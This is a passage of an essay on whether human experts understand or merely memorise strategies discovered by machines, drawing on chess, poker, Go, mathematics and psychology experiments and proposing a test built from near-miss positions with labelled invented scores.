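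Sadler and Regan (2019) had access to further games and to the researchers, and in *Game Changer* they organised AlphaZero's play by theme. In one theme, "the march of the rook's pawn", AlphaZero advances the pawn at the edge of the board until it stands close to the enemy king. Sadler, a grandmaster, wrote the explanations because AlphaZero could not give any. The book puts explanations ahead of long lines of play, so a reader can study its themes without an engine.

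*When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019) describes how Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, used these ideas in 2019. Peter Heine Nielsen led Carlsen's team of analysts, so he knew the preparation first-hand, but he also chose the examples.

| Opponent and place | What Carlsen did | Connection with AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mamedyarov, Stavanger | Pushed the rook's pawn to h6, next to Black's king | AlphaZero's preferred line in this opening, combined with a theme from its games |
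| So, Stavanger | Offered a pawn on move 10 | The same move in an AlphaZero training game |
| Aronian, Zagreb | Castled queenside where White had always castled kingside | A general idea about the king's freedom to move |
| Matlakov, Isle of Man | Sacrificed a pawn for lasting pressure | A game between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with the moves in a different order |

Against Mamedyarov, White's pawn on h6 and Black's own bishop on h8 confined the black king. White was a pawn down and had no immediate threat, but if Black tried to free the position with the f-pawn, White could often reply with a dangerous diagonal check. Nielsen judges that Black was strategically lost, although Mamedyarov drew the game.

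Two months earlier, Mamedyarov could have pushed his own rook's pawn next to Carlsen's king, but he made the traditional move instead. Neither the live commentators nor the players at the press conference mentioned the push. Nielsen takes this as a sign that the idea had not yet caught on. One missed move is weak evidence of when the idea caught on, but researchers could collect all the positions where the push was good and calculate how often players chose it each year.

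The game against So shows how easily a copied move can lose its context. The move came from a training game that the researchers had forced AlphaZero to begin from a position it rated poorly, and it offered the pawn because it rated every other move as worse. Someone who saw only the move might conclude that AlphaZero rated the whole opening highly. On the next move, So departed from AlphaZero's line, and Nielsen admits that the play then became inaccurate. We would expect this when a memorised sequence runs out, but strong players also make mistakes in blitz games like this one.

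Carlsen's queenside castling against Aronian looks more like understanding. Sadler and Regan had noticed that AlphaZero tends to keep free squares near its king. After Carlsen castled, his king had four free squares and Aronian's had two. Nielsen writes only that AlphaZero "might approve" of the move, so he was extending a principle rather than reporting AlphaZero's output. Carlsen's team could still have found or checked the move with another engine. Carlsen also did not follow the idea fully a few moves later, when he brought a rook towards Black's king, though Nielsen thinks pushing the h-pawn to h6 might have been stronger.

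Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to establish AlphaZero's causal effect on human play by comparing play before and after it appeared. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they conclude that at least the highest-rated player in history, Carlsen, learned and adopted ideas from AlphaZero, and that other players may have done so too.

An idea can be new and well understood and still affect only a few games. Tyler Cowen, discussing the abstract, accepts that AlphaZero showed that pushing the rook's pawn is often better than people had thought. But he doubts that this explains much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019, and he thinks that online play and ordinary engines have improved chess far more.

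Carlsen credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov with changing his style, but some of his surprising ideas in 2019 were much older. Sadler, in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, describes an unexpected exchange of bishop for knight that Tigran Petrosian once played against David Bronstein to close the queenside, and notes that Carlsen repeated it that year. Researchers who look only for moves that resemble a machine's could wrongly count such a game as evidence of machine influence.

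After 2018, it also became harder to trace an idea to AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's paper, was already strong when Sadler and Regan wrote their book. Stockfish 12 brought neural-network evaluation to ordinary laptops in 2020. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), players had sometimes doubted the older engines' evaluations of slow positions. Once they trusted the new engines, they shifted in their preparation from questioning evaluations to trying to understand them.

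The same paper finds that draws in classical chess became more common at about that time and remained more common after players returned from online tournaments. Players would draw more often if they had memorised safer lines, but also if they understood difficult positions better. The paper has no data on who used an engine, and other habits changed during the pandemic.

Chess players probably both copy engine strategies and adapt them. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) describes a recent computer-like style in which players memorise long engine lines and make risky pawn pushes. Players have good reason not to copy too closely, since an opponent with the same engine can prepare for the same line. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a widespread fear that engines are making players more alike, but everyone it surveyed agreed that surprise and variety still matter in games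 between people.

### Poker solvers and the missing cards

The public record of poker is much less complete. Players who fold seldom show their cards, so an observer sees the bets but not the range of hands a player would have bet with. The spread of overbets since Libratus therefore shows that one output became popular, but not whether players bluff in the right proportion when they overbet.

Exact imitation isn't possible either. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) explains that nobody can calculate perfect play for the full game, and that balanced play doesn't fully exploit opponents' mistakes. Poker programs often begin with a balanced plan and adjust it as they learn about an opponent. Whether people adjust a solver's plan in the right direction would be a good test of whether they know what the plan depends on.

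Suppose a player has a worthless hand and can bluff by betting 50 into a pot of 100. The solver bluffs with this hand 30% of the time (an invented figure), because against a balanced opponent the bluff and a check are equally good. If the opponent folds half the time, the bluff earns an average of

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25.

If the opponent folds only one time in five, it earns

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20.

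The player should always bluff against the first opponent and never against the second. Someone who has memorised the solver's frequency will bluff 30% of the time against both. The two cases form a near-miss pair because the cards and bets are identical and only the opponent differs.

Poker players can now ask a program for a strategy in almost any situation. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker study tools, says in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) that its program calculates strategies during play for any bet size. The company reports that in 2022 the program beat Slumbot, an earlier champion program, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) That result measures how well the program plays, not what its customers learn. Customers could use the program to explore why a bet works or to memorise many more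 bets.

### Passing a discovery down a chain of learners

Outside a laboratory, researchers cannot easily give a community a machine's strategy and then take the machine away. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) did both in an experiment with 1,155 people recruited online.

Participants made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by 30 links. Each link changed their score by −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and they could see only the links that led from their current point. To reach the links worth 400, they first had to accept at least three losses of 50. The best possible score was therefore

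7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650,

while a player who avoided every loss could score at most 2,000. People dislike taking a loss, so the researchers expected few to find the better strategy.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were programs that had learned the task in about five minutes of training. All players in later generations were people. Each of them saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. For each of four networks, the learner watched that player's solution, repeated it and then tried the network alone. The learner then solved four new networks, and these solutions became lessons for the next generation.

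| Use of the better strategy | Populations that began with machines | Populations of people only |
|---|---|---|
| In every later generation | 9 | 0 |
| For a time | 6 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 14 |

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, the first generation of learners scored about 405 points more per network than their counterparts in the all-human populations. Three generations later the advantage was about 229 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 72 to 407. People therefore kept using the strategy after the machines were gone, but the advantage seems to have shrunk as they passed the strategy on.

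Participants never saw the same network twice outside the lessons, so remembering a route would not have helped. Between 30% and 50% of people in each generation of learners also wrote that they were taking losses on purpose. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so each generation had to work out the idea by watching moves. This is better evidence of internalisation than a list of popular openings, because the learners applied the strategy to new networks with no machine present.

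In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, the rule "take a loss whenever you can" was enough to do well. When they created the networks, they discarded about 9% because always taking the largest immediate reward beat always taking a loss. A learner who followed the rule blindly would have done badly in those networks. The experiment therefore shows that people learned that early losses can increase the total reward, but not that they learned to recognise when losses don't.

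The researchers propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences were too hard to pass on.

A short calculation shows why the visible advantage matters. Suppose only one player in a generation knows the strategy. Each of the eight learners sees five of the eight scores, so each has a 5/8 chance of seeing that player's. If learners always choose that player when they can, and then pick up the strategy half the time, the chance that all eight fail to learn it is

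(1 − 5/8 × 1/2)⁸ ≈ 5%.

If learners choose a teacher at random, each picks that player only one time in eight, and the chance of losing the strategy rises to

(1 − 1/8 × 1/2)⁸ ≈ 60%.

Brinkmann and colleagues found the same pattern in a computer simulation. Adding machines helped the final generation keep hard-to-find strategies when learners copied the highest scorer, but not when they chose whom to copy at random. Go and chess players also copy winners, though a single good opening move affects a game's result much less than the strategy affected scores in the experiment.

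By the last generation, every player in the populations that began with machines could trace a line of teachers back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy. We therefore can't tell what the members of a profession have learned from a program just from knowing that they all train with it.

### A winning method against Go programs

People have also learned a strategy found by a machine and used it without computer help against very strong opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its most effective method is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring, which KataGo fails to predict. The program won 1,007 of 1,052 games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any human player.

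After studying the method, human experts could consistently beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help. The best-known is Kellin Pelrine, who co-wrote the paper. Since the opposing program chooses half the moves, a player who had memorised only a few complete games would soon reach an unfamiliar position. The method also worked against programs that the attacking program had not trained against. A player who can set the trap in new games, against several opponents, probably knows which features of a position the trap depends on.

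The strategy is human-representable for games against programs of this kind, but not for Go in general. The attacking program loses even to amateurs, who see that the ring is in danger. Wang and colleagues describe this as a failure of transitivity, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. An expert who uses the method must therefore know which opponents it works against, but may not know why KataGo's network misjudges rings.

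A few experts using a reliable method does not yet mean that the community has taken it up. But their wins show that human players can carry out the machine's strategy from beginning to end without the machine, which the professional game records do not establish.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

In mathematics, a machine can supply a complete proof. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, can verify each step. When the program accepts the proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem even if they don't know why it is true, provided that the formal statement means what they intended.

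This problem is older than machine-written proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Some mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston, a leading geometer, later argued that they wanted a proof people could understand, and that few of them doubted the theorem. In the 1990s another group reduced the number of cases to 633, which was still too many to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified a complete proof with a proof assistant, which made the result more certain but did not make it easier to see why the theorem is true.

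The signs of understanding proposed for games carry over fairly well to mathematics. Mathematicians can cite a machine-proved theorem the way a player looks up a result in an endgame table. They show more understanding if they shorten the proof, use its method on another problem, or explain in a lecture which assumption makes it work and what fails without it. This work takes people much longer than a program takes to check the steps. If programs write proofs faster than anyone can study them, mathematicians will know that more and more theorems are true without being able to explain why.

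## Asking experts to predict, explain and handle changed problems

An expert who chooses well in new situations may still not know why the choices are right, just as a mathematician may rely on a machine-checked proof without understanding it. A score on ordinary held-out cases measures only how good the choices were, so researchers have also asked people to predict what a machine will do, explain its choices, and solve a problem after something in it has changed.

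### Predicting the machine

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined two prediction tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation of the machine, and must predict the machine's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the machine to give a different one. For example, a chess player might have to predict AlphaZero's next move and then, if the move is a queen sacrifice, say what change on the board would make AlphaZero play something else.

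In some early tests of this kind, people predicted the same cases that the explanations were about, and some explanations gave the answer away. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used separate cases for teaching and testing. They trained 32 undergraduates on two kinds of network, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that estimated from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual version, the researchers edited a case and asked the students what the network would now output.

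Hase and Bansal also chose test cases so that the network was right on half of them. If a network is right 90% of the time, a student who knows nothing about it but always gives the true answer will predict 90% of its outputs. On the balanced test, the same student would score 50%.

Before seeing any explanations, the students averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income data. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation in 20 comparisons and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two. LIME, which lists how much each feature pushed the output up or down, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. Showing students the most similar known case raised accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points, with almost the same margin of error. Even if no explanation had worked, about one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance.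 The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

Some people can still pass a balanced test without knowing the machine. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants and gave them only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. On several datasets the models matched the machine in more than 70% of cases, although always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. Even a model that matched all the machine's correct outputs would need to match 40% of its mistakes to reach 70%. Two systems can share mistakes simply because the same cases mislead both.

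Poché and colleagues also replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 1", so that solving the task would no longer be enough. The most successful explanation then simply revealed which label stood for which answer, and contained nothing about how the machine worked.

A Go professional has a similar advantage when predicting KataGo, because professionals' own moves match KataGo's about 40% of the time. A player who always names his own move could score about 40% without having studied the program. He would lose this advantage if the tester used only positions where his first choice differs from KataGo's.

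### The right prediction from the wrong rule

People can predict some machines very well. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. The participants practised with feedback and then predicted, without feedback, which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

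Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the algorithm's rule came to mind easily, formed a single idea, and gave the results that a person applying the same idea would expect. Participants averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the others. Simpler algorithms weren't always easier. People did well when a large language model ranked posts by the quality of the writing, but badly when the algorithm counted commas as a share of all punctuation. Anyone could apply the comma rule, but few people thought of it. A low score in this experiment therefore shows that people rarely discover a rule from examples, not that the rule is too hard to learn.

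The researchers also asked participants what they thought the rule was. Only 133 people described it correctly or almost correctly. About 100 others (8%) scored at least 80% even though their description matched the real rule weakly or not at all. Even if all 133 also scored that highly, about two in five of the high scorers had the wrong idea of the rule, or at least wrote down the wrong one. Some of them succeeded because posts with many likes also tend to have many views and reposts, so someone who looked at views could predict a ranking by likes.

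A chess student who looks at the wrong feature can succeed in the same way if that feature usually occurs together with the right one. The tester has to find positions where only one of the two is present.

Prediction tests can also underrate people who do understand. In one condition, Popowski and colleagues ranked posts by likes but added random noise, and participants averaged only slightly above 60%. Even someone who knew the rule could not have predicted the noise. Go players face a milder version of this problem. If KataGo gives one move a 54.0% chance of winning and another 53.9%, a player may know exactly why both are good and still have to guess which one the program will choose.

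### Predicting the effect of a change

Counterfactual questions should be harder to answer from memory. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked how GPT-4 would answer a related question. In a second phase, the participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the increase of roughly −3 to 7 points, so the explanations may not have helped. The participants' average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

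Participants did worst when the new question overturned a premise of the old one. For example, the first question might be whether the king of France visited Berlin, and the second whether a president would visit if France had no king. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than tossing a coin. The explanations often didn't mention the condition that had changed. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people from a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

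People may also predict the direction of an effect correctly but misjudge its size. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted from their own standing instructions to a chatbot how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Their predictions rose and fell with measurements of the chatbot's internal activity for all fifteen traits the researchers could analyse. But participants tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy by about 0.4 standard deviations. An expert might similarly know that exchanging queens helps Black but misjudge how much it helps.

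### Checking a robot's written rules

Written rules seem to make a machine's behaviour easier to predict. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 people and a game of capture the flag. A blue team of robots had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which stood still. Participants read a set of rules for the blue team's movements and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey the rules or whether some permitted plan would lose.

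Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would average 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid. Participants approved the rules too readily and were usually wrong when the rules permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have found one winning plan and stopped looking.

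Translating the symbols into English made no detectable difference. Participants more familiar with this kind of logic tended to score somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew it well were as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues had also collected 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such rules, and found that none of the authors had tested the claim on other people.

This task is harder than predicting one choice because a person must consider every plan the rules allow. A participant could understand each rule separately and still fail. Similarly, a player may learn a machine's rule for an endgame and be able to apply it in any position, but not notice that it sometimes lets the opponent escape.

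### What people say about their reasons

Experts may be less able to explain why a machine's choice is right than they expect. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out step by step how each device works and rate themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for procedures, such as baking biscuits, and for the plots of films.

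One proposed reason people overestimate their understanding of a device is that they can see its parts while it works, and mistake what they see for something they know. A Go player looking at KataGo's suggested lines could easily make the same mistake. Having players write out an explanation of a move with the program switched off is therefore a better test than asking them whether they understand it.

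Even a fluent explanation may not describe what guided the person's choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out a plausible reason from general beliefs about what causes such choices, much as an observer would.

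One objection is that the shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and came to prefer the last one they touched, so "It felt better" might have been an honest report of their experience. The experiment also differs greatly from chess, where players practise giving reasons for years. Still, it shows why a tester should compare what players say with what they do. If a player says the queen sacrifice depends on the pawn on h6, but also sacrifices when the pawn is on h7, the player did not base the choice on the pawn. A player who sacrifices only in the right positions but gives a poor reason has probably learned what matters without being able to put it into words.

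### Scoring an explanation in parts

Mathematics teachers have to tell whether a student understands a proof or has learned it by heart. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2012) divided the understanding of a proof into seven parts, each with its own kind of question. The first three concern individual statements, and the other four concern the whole proof.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good example. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor not on the list. So no finite list contains every prime. The questions in this table are illustrations and do not come from a published test.

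| Part of understanding | Question about Euclid's proof | Question about the queen sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | What is a prime number? | What does it mean for the cover of Black's king to be weak? |
| Role of a statement | Why does the proof start with a finite list? | Is the provoked pawn move the aim of the plan or a preparation for something else? |
| Reason for a claim | Why does no prime on the list divide the new number? | Why does White stand better after giving up the queen? |
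| Summary | What is the main idea, without the details? | What is White's plan, without the exact moves? |
| Structure | Which steps build the number, and which use it? | Which moves create the weakness, and which exploit it? |
| Transfer | Can a similar method prove another theorem? | Where else could a provoked pawn move prepare a sacrifice? |
| Examples | What happens if the list is 2, 3 and 5? | What happens if Black declines to move the pawn? |

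Students who have memorised the proof may think that the new number is always prime. Testing them with the list 2, 3 and 5 won't reveal this mistake, because 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31, which is prime. But the first six primes give 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. A student who understands the argument expects only that the number has a prime factor missing from the list, and 59 is such a factor.

Scoring the parts separately would show which questions the commentator who explains moves well but plays badly can answer. A student could still memorise answers to the likely questions. The transfer question is the hardest to prepare for, provided the new problem really is new. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues later developed short multiple-choice tests for three proofs. These are easy to mark, but a student may recognise a good summary without being able to write one. Conversely, a student who has found her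 own way of seeing the proof may do poorly on questions about the structure the teacher had in mind.

A larger obstacle to using this method for machine strategies is that markers can check most answers about a proof against its text, but nobody has such a text for AlphaZero. The DeepMind researchers and the grandmaster gave different reasons for the bishop move to g5, so a marker would have to decide which to accept. For now, this kind of test suits strategies with an established explanation, such as the two-pairs rule in noughts and crosses.

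### Learning a trick by rote or by principle

Changed problems avoid the need to judge an explanation, because the tester only has to know the right answer. George Katona, a psychologist, used them in *Organizing and Memorizing* (1940) to compare two ways of learning a card trick. The performer holds eight cards, deals the top one face up, puts the next one underneath the pack, deals the next, and so on. The cards must appear in alternating colours, starting with red. The right order from the top is

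red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black.

Some of Katona's students memorised the order of the cards for a card trick. Others learned to work it out by drawing a row of blanks, going through the deal on paper and filling in the colours. Students who learned the method did better on new versions of the trick.

Suppose the performer puts two cards underneath each time instead of one. The memorised order fails at the second card, which is red when it should be black. A student who knows the method can go through the new deal and find the right order:

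red, red, black, black, black, black, red, red.

A student can pass some changed problems without knowing the method. If the performer has to alternate hearts and clubs, a student who memorised the order for red and black can put hearts in place of red and clubs in place of black, and the order still works.

In the early 1950s, Ernest Hilgard and colleagues repeated the card experiment with secondary-school students. Those who learned the method took longer to learn the original trick but did better on new ones. They still made mistakes, which Hilgard's group investigated in a second study. Someone can know how to work out the order and still lose track while filling in the blanks, so a single wrong answer on a changed problem is weak evidence that they don't understand the method.

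Max Wertheimer compared memorising with understanding in *Productive Thinking* (1945). He visited a class that had learned to find the area of a parallelogram by drawing two vertical lines and multiplying the base by the height. When he drew a parallelogram in an unfamiliar position, some pupils said they had not covered that yet, and others applied the steps where they made no sense. A pupil who sees that a triangle cut from one end fits on the other, making a rectangle, can find the area of the new figure too.

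Wertheimer also paired figures that can become a rectangle in this way with similar-looking figures that can't. A child who had grasped the idea used it on the first kind and refused to on the second. These near-miss pairs also helped identify children who applied the idea everywhere. Wertheimer mostly described individual children's responses and gave few counts, so his book is more useful for its test than for estimating how many children understood.

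### Chess with shuffled pieces

Chess960 makes a comparable change to chess by shuffling the pieces' starting positions. Players usually learn which of the 960 starting arrangements they will have only shortly before the game. Openings memorised for the standard arrangement are of little use.

A chess network reportedly falls from an Elo rating of about 2750 towards amateur level in Chess960, and the drop seems to come from its dependence on memory. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* credits the result to the network's developers and gives no exact rating for Chess960. We shouldn't expect human players to fall as far, because the network chooses its moves without searching ahead, while a person whose patterns stop working can still calculate.

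The paper's own experiment tested detectors for six human ideas, such as placing a knight on a square where enemy pawns can't attack it. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each idea. The researchers trained simple detectors to recognise the ideas from the network's activations in standard chess, then tried them on the Chess960 positions. One detector's accuracy for well-placed knights fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The abstract reports a drop of 10–20%, but the paper's table shows drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the idea and the detector.

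The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. That may be right, but these detectors, like the network, were trained only on standard chess. They could have learned to rely on details of standard positions even if the network represented the idea the same way in both games. Detectors trained on Chess960 did not do well either, though they had few positions to learn from.

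Strong human players seem to keep much of their skill in Chess960. Wesley So won its first official world championship in 2019 and Hikaru Nakamura won the second in 2022, and both were already among the best players at standard chess. Most of their strongest rivals also came from standard chess, so these results don't measure how much strength a player loses.

Chess960 is a good test of whether the results of people who have studied a machine depended on prepared openings, but a weaker test of whether they understood the machine's ideas. A player may succeed by calculating well without having learned anything from AlphaZero, or may understand one of AlphaZero's plans and still fail because the plan depends on where the king usually castles. Later in the game, the pieces often reach familiar squares, and a player can again rely on remembered patterns.

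### Planning strategies discovered by AI

Chess players' thinking is mostly hidden, but some psychologists use a planning game that makes part of a player's thinking visible. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2023) describes a network of points, each hiding a reward or a penalty. Before choosing a route, a player can pay a small fee to uncover a point. The player tries to finish with the highest total after fees. Researchers can see which points the player uncovers, in what order, and when the player stops, so they can compare the player's planning, as well as the final choice, with a machine's.

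Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, used AI to find good planning strategies and taught them by giving people feedback on how they reached their decisions. They report that the improvement carried over to harder decisions in more complex environments. This is good evidence that people were not relying on memorised routes, which would be useless in a new environment. They may still have memorised a simple rule about where to look first.

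Later tutors dealt with larger problems. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), tutors demonstrated a strategy step by step in a flight-planning game. The researchers compared people taught this way with people who practised alone and people who had other kinds of tutor. In *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023), all participants took ten test trials without help in an environment with 60 points. One comparison group had no tutor and another had a dummy tutor, which helps separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of having any tutor.

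The most detailed results come from *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024), in which a tutor taught people how to gather information before choosing a project. People without the real tutor planned about as efficiently as if they had acted at random. The researchers then checked which parts of the machine's strategy people had learned.

| Part of the strategy | Share of test trials with the tutor | Share of test trials without a tutor |
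|---|---|---|
| Starting with a best first step | 56% | 33% |
| Correctly staying with a project or switching to another | 65% | 65% |
| Evaluating the current project repeatedly | 11% | 7% |

The tutor made a large difference only to the first step. People without a tutor were just as good at deciding when to switch, and hardly anyone learned to evaluate the same project repeatedly. An overall score would have hidden these differences between the parts of the strategy. The first step is the easiest part of a strategy to memorise. The table therefore shows that people learned something from the machine, but not that they knew why it worked.

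A small version of the route-planning game shows how a tester could find out. Suppose there are two routes. Each has an early stop worth 4 or −4 points and a final stop worth 48 or −48, with equal chances, and uncovering a stop costs 1 point. A player who uncovers nothing can expect to score 0. A player who uncovers one final stop takes that route if the stop is worth 48 and the other route if it is worth −48, for an expected score of

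0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 23.

Uncovering an early stop instead gives an expected score of

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 1.

A learner who remembers "look at the end first" will do as well here as one who knows that it pays to look where the values differ most. Adding more routes or stops won't distinguish the two if the largest values are still at the end. If the tester tells both learners that the large values are now at the early stops, the one who remembered "look at the end first" will keep looking there, while the other will look at the beginning.

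## An experiment that memory alone would fail

Researchers could test chess and Go experts with changes like the one in the route-planning game, where the large values moved to the early stops. They would need many such changes and a way to separate what the experts learned from the machine from what they already knew. The design below is an original proposal, and all its scores are invented.

### Four kinds of position

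Suppose chess experts study positions in which a program has found a strong move, along with the program's analysis. They then choose moves, without the program, in four kinds of position:

- *Studied positions*, which the expert has already seen with the answer.
- *Lookalikes*, new positions that closely resemble a studied one and have the same answer.
- *Near-misses*, new positions that closely resemble a studied one but have a different answer, so that the two form a near-miss pair.
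- *Disguised positions*, new positions that look unlike anything the expert studied but follow the same principle.

Psychologists have used lookalikes and near-misses since at least 1991, when Allen and Brooks taught people to sort invented animals. An animal was a "Builder" if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Each new animal differed from a studied one only in its spots, and this difference sometimes changed the right answer. When it did, people were slower or less accurate, even though they knew the rule (recounted in Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006, *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*).

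The table shows the expected scores of three learners if each position offers five plausible moves, so a guess is right 20% of the time.

| Kind of position | Exact recall | Recall by resemblance | Grasp of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Lookalike | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| Near-miss | 20% | 10% | 85% |
| Disguised | 20% | 20% | 80% |

A player who relies on memory repeats the move from the most similar position they have studied. This works on lookalikes, where the same move is still right, but does worse than guessing on near-misses, where a different move is needed. A player who understands the principle works out each move and occasionally makes a mistake, even in a position they have studied.

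On a test with only studied positions and lookalikes, the player who recalls by resemblance would average 95% and the one who grasps the principle 90%, so the test would rank them wrongly. Near-misses and disguised positions separate them because the two players should answer differently there. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) uses the same reasoning to compare models of human vision. If two models classify an image differently, at least one of them must disagree with a person's answer.

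The test still needs lookalikes, because an expert who suspects a trick might do well on near-misses by avoiding every remembered move. Studied positions are useful too, because an expert who fails on them has probably neither memorised nor understood the material.

Real learners seem to divide in roughly this way. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict one number from another. The relation formed a V, but the training examples all lay near its point. Everyone could predict new values within that range, but only some continued the lines of the V beyond it. In related studies of university students, the two groups did equally well on exam questions about material they had seen, but those who had found the rule did better on questions that required applying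 the material to something new.

### How many positions the test needs

With 12 positions of each kind, a reasonable pass mark is 7 correct answers on the near-misses and 7 on the disguised positions. A player who grasps the principle would pass both parts about 98% of the time. A player who recalls by resemblance would pass the near-miss part about once in 20,000 tests. A player with only exact recall would pass any given part about once in 250 tests, and both parts about once in 65,000.

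Four positions of each kind, with a pass mark of 3, would be too few, because about 27% of players who had grasped the principle would fail.

An average over all four kinds would hide the most important failures. Press and Golubev avoid a similar problem when scoring explanations of chess moves by testing each idea on three groups of new positions and counting only its lowest score. The same rule, applied to the three kinds of new position here, gives 20% for exact recall, 10% for recall by resemblance and 80% for grasp of the principle.

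These percentages compare learners and don't estimate everyday skill. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) likens such test items to a magnifying glass and warns against treating the scores as absolute. A player who gets 10% of near-misses right will make mistakes in fewer than 90% of positions in real games, where near-misses are much rarer.

### Building near-misses with the machine

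A tester can use the program to build near-misses and lookalikes in the same way:

1. Choose a studied position in which one move is clearly best. Press and Golubev required a lead of at least 75 centipawns, or three quarters of a pawn, over the alternative.
2. Change one feature, such as the square of a single pawn, and check that the new position could arise in a real game.
3. Run the program again. If its choice has flipped, the position may be a near-miss. If not, it may be a lookalike.
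4. Let the program search much longer, and keep the position only if the answer stays the same.

In an invented position, White can attack or play a quiet move. Each cell shows White's chances of winning with each move, with the attack listed first.

| Change | Short search | Search 100 times as long | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 55% | 63%, 55% | Studied position |
| Black's h-pawn moves one square | 49%, 56% | 48%, 56% | Near-miss |
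| White's a-pawn moves one square | 61%, 55% | 62%, 55% | Lookalike |
| Black's rook moves one square | 54%, 56% | 60%, 55% | Discard |

Moving the rook seems to make the quiet move better in the short search, but attacking is better in the longer search. A tester who relied on the short search would have wrongly marked an expert's attack as a mistake.

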